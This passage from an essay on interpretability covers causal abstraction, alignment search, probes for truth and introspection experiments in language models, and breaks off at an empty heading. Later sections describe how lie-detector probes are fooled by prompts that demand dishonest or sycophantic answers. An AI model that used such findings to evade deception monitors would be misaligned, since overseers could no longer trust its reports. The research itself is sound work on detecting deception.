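Harding raises this problem of imperfect pairs and a deeper one, which remains even when the source and base sentences differ in just one property, such as the number of the subject. The swap meets her modify condition for "plural" only if the model represents the source correctly. If BERT had represented "men" as singular, the stored vector would contain that error, BERT would still prefer "waves", and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the later layers ignore the vector. The control condition needs a similar assumption, that the model represents every other property of the two sentences in the same way. The method therefore assumes part of what it is meant to test, which is how the model represents its inputs.

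Harding accepts that the assumption is more plausible when the model gives the right output for the source. But a model can reach the right output by a shortcut, and unexplained failures are a main reason for studying these models. Swaps are particularly unsuited to explaining errors. If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, we need to know what it would do if it represented the word as a noun in that sentence, but a swap shows what it does with a vector from another sentence.

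An experimenter can make many swaps and predict the outcome of each, so that a few misrepresented sources would lower the score slightly instead of deciding the result. In *causal abstraction*, these predictions come from an algorithm.

### Two pairs of shapes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is no for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 otherwise, B₂ is defined the same way for the second two, and the output C is 1 if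 B₁ equals B₂.

An algorithm written this way is a causal model: one can force B₁ to take the value 0 and work out what follows. One can intervene on a network too. The algorithm H abstracts the network L if there is a translation τ from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables, and a matching ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

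for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as intervening on the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out, this equation does not settle where in the network each variable is. A *constructive* abstraction does, by giving each variable its own group of neurons.

A hand-built network, adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper, shows how this works. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units, max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and the same two for x₃ and x₄. If the first two inputs are the same, the first two units are both 0, and if they differ, one of the units is 1. Those two units together therefore play the part of B₁. Let d₁ be their sum and d₂ the sum of the other two. The later layers compute

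max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)),

and the network answers "yes" when the result is 0. If one pair matches and the other does not, the result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". In every other case it is 0.

Now suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0), for which the answer is "yes", and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying the first two hidden units from the source sets d₁ to 1 and leaves d₂ at 0, so the answer changes to "no". In the algorithm, the corresponding swap sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 1, which also gives "no". The proportion of swaps on which a network and an algorithm give the same answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. For the hand-built network it is 100%.

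### Why the space has to be rotated

Networks that learn from examples don't match an algorithm as neatly. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, then searched the first hidden layer for groups of neighbouring neurons that behaved like B₁ and B₂. With the best groups, the network's output matched the algorithm's on only 60% of swaps, compared with 50% for guessing.

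Their explanation is that each neuron takes part in encoding several variables, and they illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. It has to output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for any other input, so the network is always right. Suppose that h₁ stands for the first input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first input should turn the base into (1, 1) and the answer into "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer stays "false". If one first rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly x₁. Copying that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives 1.88, and the answer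 is "true". The network had kept the two inputs separate all along, but not in separate neurons.

In general, let R be a rotation of the activation space and D a matrix that keeps some of the rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The edited vector is

h′ = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_base + D R h_source).

The method that finds R is *distributed alignment search*. The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. For each of many base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the swap ought to produce. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make the network give those answers after the swap, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates for the intervention, the best of three searches reached these accuracies, measured on the data used for the search:

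| What the algorithm computes in between | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Whether the first pair is the same | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| Which object comes first | 52 | 53 | 51 |

All three algorithms solve the task, but only the first matches the network perfectly, and only in the first layer. Geiger and colleagues also tried to split the part that represented "the first pair is the same" into smaller parts, including one for the identity of the first object. The best match they found was 51%, so the network seems to store the relation rather than the objects.

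In a second experiment, BERT had to classify whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, as "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi" in place of "car". At the ninth layer, a 256-dimensional intervention matched the variable "the first word entails the second" on every swap. Unlike in the first experiment, a second rotation could split the matching part into the identities of the two words, with 98% accuracy. The apparent representation of entailment was a representation of the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment. A perfect score for a variable therefore does not rule out a finer description of the same state.

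A partial swap is also less realistic than swapping whole vectors, because it can produce a vector outside the model's normal range. Grant and colleagues prove this for simple shapes. For example, if a model's normal vectors fill a circle of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so lies outside the circle. They also measured such shifts in three kinds of intervention, including a version of alignment search.

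### Content from causal role

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the match to say what intermediate states are about. They assume the inputs and outputs already have contents. In their example, x₃ and x₄ stand for the expressions on two faces, and the output stands for "yes" or "no". The variable B₂ then has the content "those two faces have the same expression", because of what determines its value and what its value affects. If B₂ abstracts a part of a network, that part stands in the same causal relations, so it inherits the same content.

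Geiger, Harding and Icard check the proposal against Harding's three criteria. Within the algorithm, B₂ carries information about sameness, because its value always shows whether the faces are the same. The algorithm uses that information, because C is right only if B₂ is right. B₂ can also misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets B₂ to 0, the algorithm treats them as different and gives a wrong answer. A network that matches the algorithm therefore meets the Information and Use criteria. Misrepresentation is harder to carry over to the network, because an experimenter caused the error in the example. To account for errors that arise when a network runs normally, they turn to networks that match an algorithm imperfectly. This raises the question of why the algorithm, rather than the network's actual behaviour, should set the standard.

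The proposal is a form of conceptual role semantics. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open whether causal role is all there is to content, but their argument relies on causal role, which can only pass on content that is already there. For example, if x₃ and x₄ stood for the directions of two arrows instead of two expressions, the same part of the same network would represent sameness of direction. This dependence on existing content is a minor problem for claims about grammar, but the claim that GPT-3 represents a doctor as male faces the difficulty that conceptual role theories have in explaining reference to things outside the text.

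### When every network implements every algorithm

The argument also depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task. It computes D₁, whether the first pair is the same. It also computes D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. No part of the circuit computes whether the second pair is the same, but one can define B₂ as 1 when D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise, which gives the right value on every input. With D₁ as B₁, the circuit matches the original algorithm perfectly.

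For example, suppose both pairs match in the base, so D₁ = D₂ = 1 and B₂ = 1, and the swap takes D₁ = 0 from a source. The algorithm outputs 0 when B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. To keep B₂ at 1 while D₁ becomes 0, the translation also has to change D₂ to 0, which makes the network output 0. Changing D₁ alone would not have changed the output. The translation computed the comparison and wrote the result into the circuit.

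Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is always possible. If there is no limit on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, except that it must be reversible, then any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs give different activations. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding.
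- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify the input from the activations, and so work out the value of any variable in the algorithm. The third ensures that some vector will make the network give whatever answer the algorithm gives after a swap, and that the map can supply that vector. Success is then guaranteed in advance, as it is with unlimited probes. Tiago Pimentel, who helped prove the result about probes, also co-authored this one.

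A map that exists may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, once with linear maps and once with a *reversible network*, which can represent non-linear maps and run backwards. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply by the third layer, as it had in the original study. With the reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer singled out the first layer as the place where the network holds the two relations. The most flexible map still exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which could not do the task.

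They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task. With a sufficiently complex map, all four matched the algorithm perfectly, and so did untrained models. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A high score with a flexible map is therefore not even evidence that the model can do the task.

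None of the three kinds of map scored above about 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object, although the information seemed to be in the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard take such failures to learn a map as evidence of how contrived the required maps are. But the other algorithms were easy to match, so the difficulty of learning contrived maps prevents a match only in some cases.

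### Restricting the maps

An experimenter could accept only simple maps, such as linear ones. This would exclude the circuit with the idle D₁, because comparing D₁ with D₂ is not a linear operation. Linear maps also gave more sensible results for Pythia. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose over training roughly as the model's own did, while the most complex map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear encoding, though they cannot justify that formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Restricting the maps in this way means adopting the Linearity Constraint, and the doubts about that constraint apply here too.

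Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model still chooses verbs by grammatical number. An alignment map can use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. For example, the first coordinate of a vector might be gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the second might be number, with positive values giving a plural verb. Two sentences with the singular subjects "man" and "woman" both have a number value of −0.5. Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence changes (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Copying it the other way changes (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Gender therefore appears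 to affect the verb's number, although the model never uses it.

In that example, the verbs the model ordinarily produces would show that the algorithm is false. A spurious link is harder to notice when the algorithm agrees with the model's ordinary behaviour and only the location is wrong. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such links in pretrained models, in a syntactic agreement task and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a model.

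### Adding a theory of content, or demanding generalisation

Some philosophers would use a theory of what the network's states represent to restrict the maps. Only interventions that change one meaningful content into another would then count, which would rule out most contrived maps. This may be right about what computation is, but it undermines the argument above, because we cannot infer the contents from the algorithm if we need to know the contents before we can tell which algorithm the network implements.

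Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to accept the theorem. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if any translation at all produces the match, because even a contrived translation gives an experimenter perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains much. If a child passes the test with faces and we credit her with the general algorithm, we expect her to pass with arrows pointing up or down too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we withdraw the claim that she represents sameness in general. Likewise, a match found on one set of inputs should predict what the network does on others. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

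The experiments partly support this demand. When Sutter and colleagues tested their Pythia maps on names not used in the search, accuracy was low, so those maps had learned facts about particular names. But a false match can also generalise. The link between gender and verbs in the toy model would hold for every new sentence with a male or female subject, because the idle neuron would respond and a change along the diagonal would still affect the verb. Ruling out such a match would also require showing that the first direction has an effect of its own, for example by changing it without changing the other. Another useful check is to search an untrained network of the same size. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 and found no gain over chance for small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

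### Matching claims to evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places these difficulties on the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung covers associations, such as a probe's accuracy, and the second covers the average effects of interventions. The third covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether the output for a given input would have been different if a given state had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. An interchange intervention shows that changing a component is enough to change behaviour, on average, over the inputs tested. It does not show that the component is necessary or that no other would do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that such alternatives exist, since many different algorithms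 can match the same network.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. The count depends on their own judgments about how strong a claim each verb makes.

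They also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable in language models, which seems at odds with a point Vig and colleagues make. No patient can both take a drug and not take it, but a model can process the same sentence with and without a swap, so the experimenter sees both outcomes. Vig and colleagues are right about swaps of specified numbers, but claims about a property are harder to verify. To find out what BERT would have done if it had represented this subject as plural, the experimenter has to decide which numbers to change and which to hold fixed, and running the model again does not settle that.

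Joshi and colleagues argue that experiments can narrow the possible explanations to a class that none of the available tests can tell apart. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, so it takes a magnet to distinguish them. Similarly, a method that learns from pairs of texts can separate sentiment from topic only if some of the pairs differ in one but not the other.

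## Which property is represented when several go together

In "The man ____ at us", the subject is also the noun nearest to the verb. Suppose a researcher uses only sentences like this to train one probe for the grammatical number of the subject and another for that of the nearest noun. Both probes get the same vectors and labels, so their accuracy, selectivity and description length are the same, and a high score supports both properties equally. "The man with the children ____ at us" can distinguish the two properties, because its subject is singular and its nearest noun is plural.

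In a toy example, a vector's first entry is the subject's number and its second is the nearest noun's, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Short sentences give only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a probe that reads the first entry, a probe that reads the second and a probe that averages the two give the same output. On the longer sentence the vector is (1, −1), and these probes output 1, −1 and 0. If a probe starts with equal weights on the two entries, training on short sentences keeps them equal, because the entries never differ. The trained probe therefore averages the entries and cannot classify the longer sentence, even though the vector contains the subject's number.

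A *dissociation test* shows which of two properties a given probe follows by using inputs on which they differ. To find out whether the vector also carries the other property, the researcher has to train a new probe on such inputs. Each test separates only the properties that differ in its inputs. In the longer sentence, "man" is both the subject and the first noun, so a probe that outputs "singular" there might be following the first noun. To rule that out, the researcher needs a sentence like "Near the children the man ____", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular.

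### What held-out data can exclude

On Shea's theory, a system can exploit a correlation only if the correlation holds across some region of values and for a single, or "univocal", reason. The second condition is meant to exclude coincidences. Harding argues that a successful probe shows that both conditions hold, because the task's inputs determine the region and success on unseen inputs is the hallmark of a univocal reason.

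With few sentences and hundreds of entries per vector, some combination of entries will match the training labels by luck. Testing on unseen inputs exposes this, because the match will disappear on new sentences. But if the experimenter collects only short sentences, the nearest noun will be the subject in every test sentence too, so the test can't separate the two properties. A probe can also succeed on unseen inputs for more than one reason. "These men" marks the plural on both words, so a probe could follow the first word where there is one like "these" and the noun's ending elsewhere, and still generalise well.

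Even a careful split of the data can leave such a correlate in place. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested whether Google's Gemma 3 4B encodes the difference between coherent statements and contradictions or paradoxes. The 85 statements came in 17 families, each with one coherent statement and four versions of a puzzle such as "This sentence is false." Lee kept whole families out of training, and the best probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers given only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54. But in every family the coherent statement was also the one written as a control, so the two properties had identical labels. Lee acknowledges this and notes that the weak results from wording reduce the concern but don't remove it.

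### Probes for truth

The most detailed debate about correlated properties concerns truth. If a language model encodes whether a statement is true, a probe could flag falsehoods in its output. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, about half of them true. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30B and added a seventh subject, capitals. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer. Because the test subject was absent from the training data, this is a stronger result than success on new sentences from the same source.

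They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy of the probes in three late layers. The probes with wider training were trained on all seven original sets, including the un-negated versions of the test statements, and on negated statements about the other subject.

| Test statements (accuracy, %) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
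|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, wider training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, wider training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

Accuracy below 50% suggests a systematic error. A probe that responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would give the same answer with and without "not", so it would get every negated statement wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably found some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

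More varied training statements might solve the problem of negation, but a deeper one, they argue, would remain. A researcher can only train on statements that people can label with confidence, which leaves out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. The remaining true statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to scientists. To separate "true" from "accepted by the scientific community", the researcher would need a statement that is true but not accepted, and nobody can confidently label one.

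A method that needs no labels, by Collin Burns and colleagues, seems to avoid this. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. However, a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a negation and 0 to every sentence with one also has a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly this result when they tried the method. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for the plain statements and 0.04 for the negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. They had normalised the vectors to hide the negation, but the probe still detected it. A better normalisation might work, but the probabilities of "x is true and commonly believed"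 and of its denial also add up to 1, so consistency cannot single out truth.

Yetman thinks the worry is legitimate but "no different in principle" from the familiar worry that models rely on heuristics. For example, researchers found that BERT relied on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It did well on ordinary test sets but failed on sentences designed so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer. In the same way, a probe can pick up something that correlates with truth. Yetman argues that such a probe is still informative, because a vector that carries information about the correlate also carries indirect information about truth. Similarly, cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

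He is right that the information is there, which is all the Information criterion requires. But the example of vision relies on what the brain does with the signals later, so we can't use it to determine what a vector is about when all we have is a probe. The comparison with heuristics also works less well for truth than for BERT's shortcut. Researchers exposed that shortcut by writing sentences on which it gave the wrong answer, which they could do because they knew the right one. The same method works for negation but not for "accepted by the scientific community".

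### What later truth probes follow

Probes on newer models handle negation better, though only in some layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." They scored each probe by how often it gave a true statement a higher reading than a false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. On such statements, the probes were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, while those from the middle layers did well.

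To explain the reversal, let t be a statement's truth (+1 or −1) and p its polarity (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated). "Paris is not in Australia" has t = 1 and p = −1, so t × p = −1, which is the truth value of the sentence without "not". On affirmative statements, t and t × p are the same, and on negated ones they are opposites. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation in the vectors that lies along a direction for each. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for t × p and 0.1 for t. They were equal at layer 12, and t had the larger share in the middle layers. This does not fully explain the earlier collapse, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of a different model, but it does show that failure at one layer is weak evidence about the whole model.

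Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that researchers have read too much into failed transfer. A probe may fail on a new kind of statement because it mixes a general direction with a specific one, as the averaging probe does in the toy example. They found that how well a probe transfers depends on a similarity between two probes' weights u and w that takes the test data into account:

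cos_Σ(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the entries vary together in the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the toy example, the probe for the subject is (1, 0) and the probe for the nearest noun is (0, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. On short sentences every entry of Σ is 1 and the weighted similarity is 1. If the two numbers vary independently it is 0, and if they always differ it is −1, which is the kind of reversal that occurs with negation.

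In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked on the other four. These probes scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please the user, and on statements made after the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", when false statements are what the user wants. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each, so one direction in the activations separates true from false in all these cases. But pushing the activations along the most general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing along directions specific to one domain improved them. The general direction therefore meets the Information criterion, but these experiments give no evidence that it meets the Use criterion.

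The request for dishonesty separates truth from doing what the user asked, and many probes sold as lie detectors turn out to follow the latter. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three sets of inputs in which truth runs against a rival property:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
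- *Persona belief*: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but whom nobody has told to say so.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

They also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, and tested whether probes could distinguish the character's answers from correct ones when both came after the same character prompt. The table gives the scores on Llama 3.3 70B, on the same scale as before, for their own probe and four of the eight earlier probes.

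| What the probe learned from | Character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
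| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. The new probe is a linear classifier like the others, but its training data include questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer, so the true answer and the compliant answer differ. Its perfect scores are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because they were not in the training data.

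On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on the characters, so it must follow some further property that nobody has identified. The results also cannot show whether the new probe follows what is true or what the model says by default. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly when it plays no character, so these two properties have the same labels throughout their data. They did this on purpose, because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief.

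### Altered activations or unusual ones

Experiments on whether models can introspect face the same problem. In one, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for some concept to a Claude model's activations in some trials but not in others, and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". It reported one in a fair share of the altered trials and seldom in the rest. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the reports could track either.

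To separate these properties, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. They used open models because outsiders cannot run the version of Claude that Lindsey tested. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced his result, but they also reported an injected thought in many of the trials with the obsession prompt. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its activations had been manipulated, while Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. The reports could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

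The size of the activations is an even simpler rival explanation. Suppose adding a vector makes the activations larger, and a feature that responds to size makes the sentence "my activations were altered" more probable. The reports would be accurate, but the feature would track size. Singh and colleagues propose testing for this with large activations that were not altered and altered activations that are not large. In two dimensions, let the normal vector be (3, 4), which has length 5. Adding (3, 4) gives (6, 8), with length 10, whereas adding (1, −1) gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. A detector of interventions should respond to both additions, but not to unusual text that produces a vector of length 10 by itself. A detector of size would respond to the first addition and to the text, but not to the second addition.

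Differences in vector length can dominate the variation in real activations. At layer 12 of Gemma 3, Lee found that 92% of the variation among the 85 vectors lay along one direction, and that a vector's position along that direction correlated almost perfectly with its length. When Lee rescaled all vectors to the same length, the leading direction accounted for only 26% of the variation.

Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations and must predict the labels of new sentences. In one, the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". A model could predict these labels by judging the ethics of the sentences, without access to its activations. So Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, which gave the probe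 a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

They do not conclude that models cannot introspect. But a model that could tell the two interventions apart might do so by recognising a telltale pattern rather than by introspecting. They would see stronger evidence of introspection if the state responded to different kinds of abnormality and later layers used it as information about the model's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer.

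### When nothing separates the candidates

When properties are correlated, Harding recommends running the interventions on inputs where they differ. She concedes that if an experimenter cannot change the information about one property while preserving the information about the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

When all the sentences are short, every successful probe for the subject's number is also a successful probe for the nearest noun's number. Harding's ablate condition requires an edit to make these probes less certain, and her control condition requires it to leave their predictions unchanged, so no edit can meet both. This is a different problem from two properties sharing a vector. Harding notes that correlated properties can have separate vehicles, as in the toy example, and that one pattern of activations can carry information about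 uncorrelated properties.

The experimenter chooses the task, so adding "The man with the children" to it can settle which property BERT represents without any change in BERT. That is acceptable if a claim about representation only has to explain performance on that task, because both properties explain the correct verbs equally well on short sentences. It is harder to accept for Yetman, who objects to tying representations to single tasks. He thinks the claim that a system represents something should help explain its behaviour wherever that thing matters, and a model that follows the subject will behave differently from one that follows the nearest noun once sentences get longer.

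Testing sentences in which the candidate properties differ may not show which one is represented. Suppose BERT's vector matches the subject's number in most long sentences and the nearest noun's number in the rest. The vector could represent the subject's number and sometimes be wrong, or represent a mixture of the two and always be right. Deciding between these interpretations is a form of the disjunction problem.

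No list of tests can exclude every candidate either. If there are N possible inputs and an experimenter has tested n of them, then 2^(N−n) different two-label properties fit all the results. Most are absurd, such as "the number of the subject, or the opposite if the sentence mentions a heron". We could rule these out by accepting only properties that people find natural, but the model may not divide up its inputs as people do. For example, few people would have thought to look for t × p, the truth value of a sentence with its "not" removed.

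A better way is to find out how the upstream layers produce the vector. Shea's condition seems to require this, because explaining why a correlation holds means explaining how it arises, and a probe's accuracy shows only how reliably it holds. If an experimenter found that the early layers pick out the noun on which the verb depends grammatically and copy its number, that would count against the nearest noun, the first noun and the heron all at once. Lasri and colleagues traced number from the noun to the verb's position, but they did not show how BERT identifies the subject. For truth, such an account could show something that labelled statements cannot, which is whether the reading for a claim depends on how often people assert it or on whether it fits with other things the model has stored.

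## Misrepresentation, and how to test for it

If a layer represents a property, Harding's third criterion requires that its vector for a particular input can misrepresent that property. In her example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, as in "John waltzes across the room". The sentence would then have two main verbs with nothing to join them, which would explain the error.

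### Other explanations of the same verdict

BERT could reject the sentence because its vectors at that layer carry no information about part of speech. Harding distinguishes this from misrepresentation, because a layer that never distinguishes nouns from verbs does not represent part of speech, and so cannot get "waltzes" wrong. Misrepresentation occurs when a pattern of activations does carry the information, but later layers treat one vector in it as having a label the input lacks.

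BERT could also correctly represent "waltzes" as a noun and still wrongly reject the sentence, for instance because its later layers treat "dance" as a verb that never takes an object.

The mistake could instead be the probe's. A linear probe on ELMo gave the right tag to about 97% of words. Some of its errors may reflect errors in ELMo's vectors, and others come from the probe, which is only a stand-in for the layers that read those vectors.

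For properties such as truth, a false output can also be deliberate. A model asked to play a flat-earther will write that the earth is flat, even if its activations encode that statement as false. Its internal state would be wrong only if it encoded the statement as true.

### The correct intervention

To tell these cases apart, Harding proposes a special case of the modify intervention called a *correct intervention*, which moves the reading of a vector towards the true label and leaves everything else nearly unchanged. (The next section discusses what makes a label the true one.) On her definition, the vector h(s) misrepresents the property if and only if a correct intervention improves the output "in an expected way". She advises running the test on the system's failures, since one can expect an improvement only there.

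The experimenter picks a layer and takes its vector for "waltzes". BERT's classifier uses only the final layer's vector for a marker at the start of the text, so editing the vector for "waltzes" after the last layer could not change the classification. The edit has to come early enough for later layers to pass its effect on to the marker.

Suppose a part-of-speech probe gives "waltzes" a 27% probability of being a noun. The experimenter edits the vector until every successful proxy gives "noun" a higher probability, without changing the outputs of probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", and then runs the remaining layers. If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the vector misrepresented the word. Harding would repeat this for each component that might contain the error. It would also be sensible to make the same edit in a sentence with a second fault,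 such as "John danced waltzes across room the". If the probability of "grammatical" rises there too, the edit has probably made BERT more likely to accept sentences in general.

The control condition is hard to apply here. As a verb, "waltzes" is singular and would be the main verb of its clause, while as a noun it is plural and the object of "danced". An edit that changes only the part of speech therefore produces a singular noun spelled "waltzes" that acts as a main verb, which no English sentence contains. The experimenter has to let the properties that depend on part of speech change too, and decide in advance which ones those are. Harding expects experiments to meet the control condition only approximately, but her definition does not distinguish a side effect from a consequence of the correction.

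The definition also covers more than errors in the ordinary sense. If the probe gives "noun" and "verb" 50% each, moving the vector towards "noun" may improve the verdict. The same may happen if the probe already gives "noun" 73% and the edit raises it to 95%, perhaps because the later layers need strong evidence to classify a sentence as acceptable. Both vectors would count as misrepresenting the word, because their readings differ from the true label of 100% noun. To show that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, the experimenter must also show that the proxies favoured "verb" before the edit.

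### Possible errors and actual ones

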